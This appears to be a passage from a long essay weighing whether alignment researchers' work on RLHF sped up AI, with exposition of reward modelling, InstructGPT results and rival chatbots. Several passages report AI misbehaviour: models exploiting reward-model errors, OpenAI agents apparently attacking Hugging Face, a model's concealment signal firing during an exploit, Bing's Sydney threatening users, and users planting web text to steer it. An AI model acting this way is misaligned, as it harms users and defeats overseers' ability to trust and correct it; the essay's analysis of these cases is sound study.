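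A hundred independent causes still could not be worth 50 units each, but the causes on Christiano's list aren't independent. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI, for example, depended partly on what OpenAI had built with the transformer. His argument is a good reason not to credit every event with an enormous effect, but it can't show that this particular effect was small. The two men later found that much of their disagreement about investment came from how broadly each defined the term.

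A broader version of the case for fundamentals, which doesn't depend on RLHF, holds that the transformer, cheaper computing and the budgets of large firms were mostly responsible for ChatGPT and the scaling of language models. Christiano made part of this case when he corrected a commenter who believed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy. The transformer came from Google researchers doing ordinary work on language. Alec Radford at OpenAI then trained one to predict text, which Christiano called a natural thing to try and unrelated to alignment. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

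The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in an essay on what he called the bitter lesson of AI research that general methods win in the long run because computing power keeps getting cheaper, though he was writing about the whole field rather than chatbots. A commenter on *What just happened?* applied similar reasoning to this history, arguing that organisations with no connection to AI safety were already scaling up neural networks in 2012. Even this commenter thought the safety community might have brought progress forward by as much as two to four years. That is a long time in this industry, so alignment researchers could have mattered a great deal even if cheaper computing was the main cause of progress.

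Fundamentals also don't explain why OpenAI got there before Google, which had invented the transformer and had far more money but held back. Christiano included Google's decision to hold back in his own list of causes. That list fits better with the idea that many decisions each mattered somewhat than with the idea that decisions matter little.

### The charge Christiano takes more seriously

Christiano told Habryka that the big argument for a harmful effect was about people motivated by safety being involved in training language models at all, rather than about RLHF. He called this a more interesting disagreement, but did not say he accepted the argument.

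His defence of RLHF doesn't answer it, because much of that defence assumes that large language models already existed. Schulman moved to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed, and the public could underestimate language models only because they had become so good. If alignment researchers were partly responsible for GPT-3, they helped create the conditions that made RLHF easy to replace and left the public underestimating language models.

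The work on RLHF is also hard to separate from the work on larger models. Christiano writes in his history of the project that Irving's team had to build significant infrastructure for scaling and working with language models, because it was doing its research while others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. Even if RLHF added little to ChatGPT, some of the team's engineering for it may have helped OpenAI build bigger models.

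## The view that they speeded AI up and were right to

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?*. He wrote that as he read about the projects Christiano had chosen, he kept thinking he would have chosen them too. He also accepted that many of the projects on Ngo's list had made AI more valuable commercially and so brought in investment. He said that if people following the same policy as his had made things worse, he ought to change it. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero.

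Geoffrey Irving described this trade-off from experience when he explained why he joined the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work at the laboratories makes AI safer and also speeds it up. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but added, "I found them uneasy to live in day to day".

People who hold this view have to explain what good the speedup did. Christiano only partly agrees with them, since he thinks the speedup was small, but several of their arguments come from him.

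### Working on models that exist

The basic argument is that researchers can't learn to control capable AI without studying it. Anthropic wrote in its first paper that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. For years alignment researchers had the excuse that general and highly capable AI did not exist, but that excuse ended with large language models. Christiano got poor results from debate on models the size of GPT-3, which suggests that some of this research did have to wait for larger models.

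Marks adds that alignment progress will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, an assistant that ignores its instructions annoys customers and worries alignment researchers for much the same reason. Future systems may have deeper problems, but Marks expects methods for solving them to make ordinary products behave better too. If he is right, the fact that research made a model more profitable doesn't show that the research was a mistake.

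Slowing AI down by declining to make it do what people want reminded Christiano of lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would oppose new ones. In his view, that might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm that taxes do.

A commenter answered Marks with Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible safety problems. Companies and politicians can easily recognise legible problems, and companies will work on those without encouragement. If alignment researchers solve them early, the alarming failures that make everyone take notice come early too. The world then has no more time after those failures than it would have had anyway, and fewer years before them, when a few people might have worked on illegible problems, which are hard to explain and which no customer will pay to fix. The commenter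 granted that most work on illegible problems would fail, but thought that even a record of the dead ends would be useful. Another reader argued that a company that can't align a model can't release it, and then has less money to develop the next one.

One reply was that this argument confuses two levels of legibility. A company may see a problem clearly enough to work on it long before governments and competitors would agree to stop until it is solved. Companies might therefore not finish the work in time, and early help could matter. The person who replied still accepted a weaker version of the argument, that legible problems attract effort from many people, so one more researcher adds less.

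The weaker version seems right, and Marks more or less concedes it. He says researchers with no particular interest in safety could often do the alignment work that goes into commercial models. He still wants safety researchers to spend some time on it, partly so that they notice simple improvements, such as training tasks that are harder for a model to cheat on, and know how to get a safety measure into a real product quickly.

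Marks also proposes testing his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read his research. He admits he publishes less than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is routine, and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make competitors' models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. Unpublished research can still make Claude safer, but it does nothing for other companies' models, and a better Claude puts pressure on those companies to keep up.

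### Starting with the simplest method

Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on, so they had little interest in the subtler problems with doing so. Debate and iterated amplification also depend on learning from expensive judgements, so he decided to get basic training on human judgements working first. He hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models by about the end of 2018, but later said this timetable had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

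Marks defends this order on scientific grounds. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have told why without results from plain RLHF for comparison. The arguments between the AI systems might have helped the human judge, or the model might just have learned from the judge's verdicts, as it would have under RLHF, with the debate adding nothing.

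OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text is an example of what researchers can learn from a first step. If a language model is trained too hard against a reward model, it learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and its scores can keep rising while people like its summaries less. Yudkowsky praised the researchers for anticipating and measuring this weakness. A comment on *What just happened?* quotes him as calling such foresight unprecedented at the time and still uncommon. He was praising a research habit, so we can't tell from this whether he thought RLHF was a promising way to make advanced AI safe.

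Ngo complains that the promised next step hardly ever came. He says he knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and that neither went very far. Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements in RLHF with AI judgements, then used models to write tests for other models and help find their weaknesses. One could call this scalable oversight, since AI is helping people supervise AI. Ngo thinks Anthropic now uses AI this way so pervasively and haphazardly that it can't reliably track whether its current models are deceiving it.

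He also disagrees with Marks about how science makes progress. He says researchers learn very little by asking whether debate "works" and could learn a great deal by studying it with the curiosity Darwin brought to birds and beetles. Marks distrusts this approach because researchers easily persuade themselves that they have understood something, and a practical application is a good way to check.

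Marks explains persuasively why RLHF had to come before debate, but this justifies the work only up to the summarisation paper. Christiano says the method seemed ready for production by then. Researchers already had their baseline and had measured one of its main weaknesses. Turning the method into InstructGPT and ChatGPT needed further justification.

### Language models as the safer route

Some alignment researchers also argued that if AGI was coming, it would be better for it to come from language models than from agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. Such agents start with no knowledge of people and learn whatever behaviour earns them reward, whereas a language model starts by imitating what people have written, so it picks up human concepts and does much of its work in words that people can read.

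Marks thinks this argument looks good in retrospect. He says today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, largely because they refrain from it. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also of some use for tasks where success can't be tested automatically, such as investigating why another model misbehaved. He can imagine AI having turned out superb at increasing a bank balance and useless for such tasks. He notes that many people attribute current models' good behaviour mainly to "persona selection", the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text and further training picks out a decent one.

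The obvious objection is that the same researchers then added reinforcement learning. Ngo takes this as a sign of insincerity, but it also raises a technical worry. The more a model is trained for reward, the less reason there is to expect it to keep behaving like the human writers it first imitated. Christiano doubted that RLHF was more dangerous than imitation for an equally useful model, but he was uncertain and thought only experiments could settle it. He also thought that if RLHF did carry special risks, people were far more likely to avoid them by studying the method than by hoping nobody would use it. This is a good reason to study RLHF, but it gives much less support to helping a company sell models trained with it.

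Ngo says that language models were a crucial bottleneck for AI, so people who worked on them sped up the whole field, whatever effect they had on its safety. As he recalls, DeepMind's virtual world produced little. If agents of that kind were nowhere near AGI, language models weren't replacing a dangerous alternative that was about to arrive. They may still have led the industry to a safer approach, but they also got it started years earlier.

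It is also unclear how much of the good behaviour Marks describes is due to alignment research. Ngo agrees that many things have gone much better than people expected, but he attributes most of this to luck. Marks accepts that the difference between luck and research matters. Readable reasoning looks more like luck, since it comes largely from training on text, which developers would have done anyway. Alignment researchers deserve more credit for the models' restraint, because companies deliberately train for it. Marks also says that this restraint has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

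The evidence on deception is just as hard to interpret. One commenter pointed to Anthropic's finding that, in its model Mythos Preview, an internal signal associated with concealment became active as the model wrote the line that set off an exploit. Another commenter was unimpressed and offered to bet $90 against $10 that in 30 years people will agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. This commenter thought existing methods could detect a model thinking explicitly about deceiving someone but would miss a model that deceived itself.

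The value of these improvements depends on the plan they serve. Marks hopes that developers can build a series of AI systems, each of which fails to take over and helps people make the next one safe. On this plan, a model that is slightly less inclined to sabotage safety research, or slightly better at helping with it, makes every later model more likely to be safe. Ngo objects that nobody has a reliable measure of how close a system is to being able to take over, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed. He also warns that "safe" means something quite different for current systems than for much more powerful ones.

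### Passing the dangerous level slowly

The overhang argument goes further than the others because it treats an earlier start as a benefit in itself. The commenter's version compares monthly progress at the same level of capability, not on the same date. It holds that after an earlier start, fewer chips exist when AI reaches each level, so progress through that level is slower.

More months with nearly dangerous AI systems are valuable if that is when people can do the most about the danger. Christiano believes it is, because he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to posing a real risk. Politicians may also find such systems harder to dismiss.

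An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI computing power this year, 2 next year and 4 the year after, and that getting from alarming AI to AI that could overpower humanity takes 3 units running for a year. If alarming AI arrives at the start of this year, the next step takes all the computing power of this year and next, so it lasts 24 months. If alarming AI arrives two years later, 4 units are available and the same step takes 9 months.

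| Case | Alarming AI arrives | Length of the dangerous stretch | AI that could overpower humanity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, expected chip supply | now | 24 months | after 24 months |
| Start delayed by two years, expected supply | after 24 months | 9 months | after 33 months |
| Early start, twice the expected supply | now | 15 months | after 15 months |
| Early start, four times the expected supply | now | 9 months | after 9 months |

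With the expected supply, the early start brings the most dangerous AI forward by 9 months. Researchers lose 24 months of preparation before the alarming systems appear, but gain 15 months in which they can study those systems. That is a good trade if a month with the systems is worth more than 1.6 months without them. Someone who thinks the essential research is slow, has to be done in sequence and doesn't require advanced models would reject the trade, while Christiano might well accept it.

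He made a weaker claim than some people who used the argument. He wrote that overhang effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, but not that a slowdown would be harmful. The overhang he had in mind included more than chips. If people underestimate AI for longer, they may react more abruptly when they learn what it can do, and if they spend little on it at first, they have more room to increase their spending suddenly. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative system cost 10 billion dollars to one in which it cost 1 billion.

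Investment is a problem for this view because impressive models persuade people to pay for more chips. The last two rows of the table show that if an early start doubles the chip supply, the extra time in the dangerous stretch falls from 15 months to 6. If it quadruples the supply, the extra time disappears and the most dangerous AI arrives two years sooner. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter doubted that the supply could grow quickly, however much anyone invests, because chip manufacturing is already at capacity. Another argued that a race would have increased the supply whenever it began, and would have done so faster if it had begun later. This is a fair criticism of my second row, which assumes that a late start sets off no such rush. But the commenter admitted that nobody had put numbers on the argument and that some numbers would reverse its conclusion.

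Sam Altman's version of the argument was particularly hard to defend. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help relieve a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have added to that overhang. A commenter who used to find the general argument extremely convincing now counts recent events as reasonable evidence against it. The commenter thinks that if the enthusiasm for language models had come four years later, the extra years of cheaper computing wouldn't have made progress much faster.

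The other objection from 2026 is that there might be a software-only singularity, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own algorithms very quickly, without waiting for new chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he points out that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take the idea seriously. If they are right to, he says, all the work they justified by the hardware overhang has directly brought it closer.

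Supporters of the argument reply that AI research done by AI also runs on chips, so even this kind of takeoff would be slower with fewer of them. The example above allows for that, because the 3 units of computing could be AI systems improving their own software. But it assumes that computing power sets the pace. If the pace depends mostly on ideas that have to come one after another, the dangerous period lasts about as long whenever it begins, and starting early only leaves less time before it. Another commenter added that rapid self-improvement will probably begin within two or three years, during the steepest growth in hardware spending. If so, attempts to use up the spare computing power came at almost the worst possible time.

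Marks defends the other technical arguments but gave up the overhang arguments, calling them "bad or half-baked in retrospect". I think the reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the supply of chips stays much the same after the public has seen what AI can do, which has become very hard to believe since ChatGPT.

### Worried people inside the laboratories

Some defenders care less about particular research than about who builds advanced AI. They say somebody is going to build it, so it should be somebody who is afraid of it. One commenter held this view because they believed that the success of alignment depends heavily on how careful the builders are, and that nobody is likely to stop AI altogether. The commenter wrote that if everyone concerned about extinction had stayed away from the work 15 years ago, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have made progress, and people trying to warn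 politicians would have looked like complete outsiders, with no worried executives to quote.

Dario Amodei, the obvious example of a worried executive, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, which an outsider could hardly have got him to do.

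Critics can cite the same essay. Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, so he was asking the industry to slow a race he had helped start. He also had less to offer on the other two proposals, which depend on competitors and governments. He had influence over Altman because he ran a company that Altman had to compete with, and building that company had added to the pressure he now wanted to reduce.

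Marks doesn't rely on this argument. He thinks sending people who care about safety into laboratories to exert political pressure is currently a weak strategy, and he expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI takes over more of the research. He says managers at Anthropic have generally responded to good arguments, and many capabilities staff there already care about safety, so one more makes little difference. He thinks people who want to improve the world almost always have better options than accelerating their favourite AI company. His suggestions include safety teams at the companies, government institutes, and independent groups such as METR, which tests what AI models can do.

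Working inside a company does bring attention, however. Daniel Kokotajlo became a prominent critic of OpenAI after leaving it. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, argued that if Kokotajlo had been far-sighted enough to refuse to join, he would have had trouble getting noticed at all. Ngo thinks that he and Kokotajlo got better at recognising and resisting pressure because they had to face it directly. But neither had planned this, and Ngo believes most alignment researchers at OpenAI got worse at it.

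Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, with each country's leaders finding sensible reasons to arm. Marks suggested that people like him might resemble engineers who make weapons more accurate, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that their work also helps the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and added that the engineers had come from a movement to prevent the war, and that their weapons were so accurate that they attracted a lot of new investment in arms.

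## What training on human feedback added to the language model

The arguments for and against the early work on RLHF depend on how much better the method made ChatGPT than imitation alone would have. Christiano thinks the difference was modest, and Ngo thinks it was large. Experiments that OpenAI's researchers ran between 2019 and 2022 give some support to both views.

### How the training works

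Developers usually apply RLHF to a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning. They ask people to choose between the model's answers because people struggle to score answers consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports this problem in early experiments, and reports that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

The reward model is a language model with an altered output. Instead of predicting the next word, it reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, the answer's score. Nobody knows what the right score is. The developers know only which answer the person chose, so they need a rule that turns scores into predictions about choices:

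probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). It gives 50 per cent when the scores are equal and approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. A one-point lead in score means odds of 2.7 to 1, the same as a lead of about 174 Elo points.

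The developers then adjust the reward model's parameters to make its average loss as small as possible. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

so it is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice the person actually made.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain return to normal. Suppose a rater prefers the answer that there is no reason to eat socks. If the reward model scores InstructGPT's answer at 1.5 and the preferred answer at 0.5, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 27 per cent, and the loss for this comparison is 1.31.

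| Sensible answer's lead over the sock theory | Predicted chance that the rater prefers it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising the lead from −1 to 0 reduces the loss more than twice as much as raising it from 1 to 3, so training has the most effect on the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. To get more comparisons from each request, OpenAI had InstructGPT's raters rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

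In the last stage, Schulman's algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers have the highest possible average of

score − β × log(answer's probability in the trained model ÷ its probability in the starting model)

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the developers set its weight, β. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.5 to about 1.2.

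Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. Ziegler and colleagues explain that without the penalty, a model rewarded only for cheerful text would become incoherent. They also give a formula for the ideal result of training, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

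Suppose the model can give only the two answers about socks. It starts with a 90 per cent chance of giving the sock theory and a 10 per cent chance of giving the sensible answer, which scores one point higher. Under the formula, the sensible answer's chance rises to 45 per cent if β is 0.5 and to more than 99.9 per cent if β is 0.1. Real training falls short of this ideal, but the formula shows how RLHF greatly raises the chance of some answers that the starting model could already write. RLHF is poor at bringing out answers that the starting model would almost never write, which is one reason the quality of the base model matters so much.

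InstructGPT's training objective had a third term, which rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

### Backflips and summaries

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games before anyone at OpenAI used it on language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, a skill that seems hard to define with a formula.

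The idea of learning from human preferences was already several years old, but the researchers made it cheap enough to use with modern neural networks. For one Atari game, they estimated the cost at about 36 dollars of labour, at the American minimum wage, and 25 dollars of computing. They also found that the method could fail. When they collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on for ever.

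Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 comparisons they trained it to continue stories more cheerfully, and raters preferred the result to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model was mostly copying. It used whole sentences from Reddit posts 71 per cent of the time and from news articles 98 per cent of the time. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the ones people had written 96 per cent of the time, but they preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences to the model's.

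The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so some raters probably looked for copying as a shortcut to judging accuracy. The 96 per cent preference rate accurately measured what the raters rewarded, but not what the researchers wanted to know. Later preference rates deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to prevent this by training their raters, answering their questions and checking their work. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size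 that had only learned to imitate.

The models trained on feedback owed part of this advantage to writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and imitation in models with 6.7 billion parameters. More importantly, the experiment didn't test Christiano's claim, which was about imitating good examples. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, many of which were poor summaries.

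### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested imitation more fairly. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked models' answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of the training. The table shows how often raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

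| Version of GPT-3 | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Base model | 85% |
| Base model with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples | 71% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

On tasks where the model had to use only the information it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

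This training took little computing compared with the base model. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF stage took 60, less than 2 per cent of the GPT-3 figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. A company that already had a large model could have drawn the same conclusion even if it cared nothing about the long-term risks of AI.

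In *What just happened?*, Ngo relies on a more striking comparison. He quotes OpenAI's statement that raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, but mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. It was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data, and that the result still holds when GPT-3 gets a prompt with examples. Ngo's confusion may come from the first figure in their paper, which he cites and which uses the large supervised model as the baseline for all the others. Ouyang and colleagues don't report in the main text how the small InstructGPT did against that baseline.

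The mistake matters because the small model had learned from both the contractors' answers and their rankings. The raters' preference for it shows that, in their judgment, the two together improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. It can't show that RLHF was better than imitation, so it doesn't refute Christiano.

Ngo would have done better to cite the comparison between two models of the same size and with the same supervised fine-tuning, only one of which also had RLHF. Raters preferred the model with RLHF 73 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

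The sigmoid rule gives a rough estimate of each stage's contribution. The 85 per cent preference for the RLHF model over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and the 73 per cent preference for it over the supervised model corresponds to a lead of 1.0. On this scale, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about two fifths of the improvement and RLHF for three fifths. The estimate is uncertain because people's preferences may not fit on a single scale. For example, the 71 per cent preference for the RLHF model over GPT-3 with a good prompt implies that the prompted GPT-3 was slightly ahead of the supervised model, but the researchers' other ratings put it behind.

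The comparison was also a little unfair to imitation, because InstructGPT was trained on rankings as well as all the supervised model's example answers. A company without RLHF could have paid its contractors to write more examples instead of ranking answers. We can't tell from the 73 per cent how good a supervised model would have been with the same total amount of human work.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, raised another objection, which Ngo reports in a footnote to *What just happened?*. She argued that InstructGPT had probably adapted too closely to the tastes of the raters it was trained to please. Ouyang and colleagues had already tested for this by hiring a second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups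 and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72 per cent of the time and those of the remaining group 70 per cent.

So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group came through the same hiring firms, and these tests would not reveal any preferences that such contractors share. OpenAI's instructions to raters could also distort the results. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

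### Imitating better examples

Christiano's own evidence was the modest difference he had seen between davinci-002 and davinci-003. These two models are a closer comparison than ChatGPT and GPT-3, because davinci-003 was a refinement of davinci-002.

But davinci-002 had also benefited from human judgements. OpenAI trained it to imitate both answers that people had written and outputs from OpenAI's own models to which raters had given top marks. This is still supervised fine-tuning, but it also uses people's ability to recognise a good answer, which was supposed to be the advantage of RLHF. The modest difference that Christiano saw was therefore between two ways of using human feedback, and it may be weak evidence of how a model trained only on human-written answers would have done.

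This supports his argument about replaceability, because collecting a model's best outputs and training on them is an obvious idea that a company could easily have thought of without ever hearing of RLHF. It gives less support to the claim that feedback itself was unimportant.

In 2023, researchers at Meta tested training by imitation alone. To make a model called LIMA, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People judged LIMA's answers to be as good as or better than davinci-003's in 65 per cent of cases, and GPT-4's in 43 per cent. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning and needs only a little more training to produce good answers.

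LIMA is the best evidence for Christiano's position, though it does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Its base model came from a different company and was newer than davinci-003's, which may explain some of its success. The researchers were also working after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant sounds like, which must have made it easier to choose 1,000 excellent examples. Less suitable examples can give worse results, even in much larger numbers. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public tasks, FLAN and T0, and the results were worse than with contractors' work on 13,000 prompts. They thought the public tasks were too narrow, because they leaned heavily towards questions whose answers a program can check, whereas most customers wanted the model to write something or suggest ideas.

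These comparisons suggest that imitation could have produced a pleasant and useful assistant if the developers had chosen the examples well. But the comparisons mostly measure the quality of typical answers, not how bad the worst ones are.

### Users who want trouble

A chatbot with a modest advantage over another on ordinary requests could have a very large advantage once the public uses both. Suppose one says something scandalous in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the other in one of every million. Testers who try each chatbot 1,000 times will probably see nothing wrong with either. After a million public conversations with each, the first will have said something scandalous in about 100 and the second in about one. Some users will also try to cause a scandal, and they will tell each other which tricks work.

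The InstructGPT results give little support to Habryka's view that RLHF mattered most here. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without this request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for something toxic, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The supervised model was the least toxic, but raters also liked it least in that test, perhaps because its answers were very short or made little sense.

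This isn't surprising, because during training the researchers had told raters to put helpfulness first, even if the request was harmful. RLHF makes a model better at whatever the raters reward, and InstructGPT's raters rewarded obedience. To get a chatbot that resists hostile users, OpenAI had to ask raters to reward refusals as well. According to ChatGPT's launch post, OpenAI also used a separate filter to warn users about some kinds of unsafe content or block it.

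LIMA also had weaknesses in safety. It responded safely to about 80 per cent of a small set of sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with clearly malicious intent. Its training included just 13 examples about safety, so more might have helped a good deal.

The usual example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, which Microsoft opened to testers in February 2023. Within days it had insulted and threatened users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Habryka argued that Sydney had been trained with the next best technique after RLHF and that the result was "economically unviable". Ngo makes a similar argument in *What just happened?* and says outright that Sydney had no RLHF.

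That claim began as a guess by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had no access to Microsoft's training methods and reasoned partly from how Sydney behaved. If we infer from the bad behaviour that Sydney had no RLHF, we can't use Sydney as independent evidence that a lack of RLHF causes bad behaviour. The claim may well be true, but the argument needs confirmation from someone who knew how Microsoft trained the model.

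Even if it is true, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney ran on GPT-4, which ChatGPT did not use at launch. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer its answers by putting text online for it to find. It may also just have been badly trained. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Christiano claimed that *good* imitation would have worked nearly as well, and Sydney doesn't seem to have been an example of that.

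Habryka agreed that poor data might explain Sydney's failures, but he doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. Such an attempt would have been a much better test than Sydney's first weeks.

Microsoft first tried a simpler fix, limiting conversations to five exchanges because Sydney tended to go wrong in long ones. Christiano had expected crude fixes of this kind to work, and Microsoft was able to keep the chatbot open, so "unviable" was too strong. But the limit made the chatbot a worse product, and ChatGPT's ability to keep track of a long conversation was one of the things that had impressed its early users. The Bing case suggests that a company could keep a poorly trained chatbot open to the public, but only by making it less useful.

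### How OpenAI's staff explained the success

Jan Leike, who helped build ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* in early 2023 that it was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier systems, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He thought OpenAI had made the model better suited to what people wanted to do with it, since it talked in dialogue, was easy to access and tried to be helpful. He also said the team didn't really understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

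John Schulman expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become a mainstream success. Liam Fedus, another researcher on the project, knew that many general chatbots had failed before and thought this one probably would too, though private tests had given the team some confidence.

These accounts fit both explanations. Leike led OpenAI's alignment team and might have been expected to credit alignment, but he mentioned the chat page alongside the training. The staff's surprise also suggests they had not recognised RLHF as what language models needed to become a mass product, though it could still have been.

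The experiments don't show whether training on human feedback attracted many more users, because they measured preferences, not demand. Raters saw answers side by side, whereas someone who visited ChatGPT saw only one. If the supervised model's answers were already good enough to bring people back, the better answers produced by human feedback might have added few users. The test requests also differed from ChatGPT's. They came from people using OpenAI's page for developers, and only about 8 per cent of the requests in the reward model's data were for chat.

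To measure RLHF's effect on demand, OpenAI would have had to send some visitors to a version of ChatGPT trained only by imitation, send others to the normal version, and count how many in each group came back. OpenAI released davinci-003 and the free chat page almost together, so we can't tell how much of the later growth in users was due to RLHF and how much to the page.

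## Whether others would have built a chatbot like ChatGPT

OpenAI had several rivals in 2022, and some of them had been building chatbots for longer. Their progress is the closest thing we have to a test of whether others would have built a chatbot like ChatGPT. If teams with no particular interest in alignment were about to produce one as good, alignment researchers made little difference to when such a chatbot arrived.

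| System | Laboratory | Date | Training after learning to predict text | Did alignment-motivated people lead it? | Could the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | None | No | No |
| LaMDA | Google | Announced May 2021 | Imitation, with human ratings used to filter and rank replies | No | Restricted demonstrations from August 2022 |
| Forerunner of Claude | Anthropic | April 2022 | RLHF | Yes | Not until March 2023 |
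| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | Imitation, including of people's corrections | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | September 2022 | Few published details | No | Yes |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | RLHF | Yes | No |
| Galactica | Meta | November 2022 | None, though its main training included some instructions | No | For three days |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | Partly | Yes |

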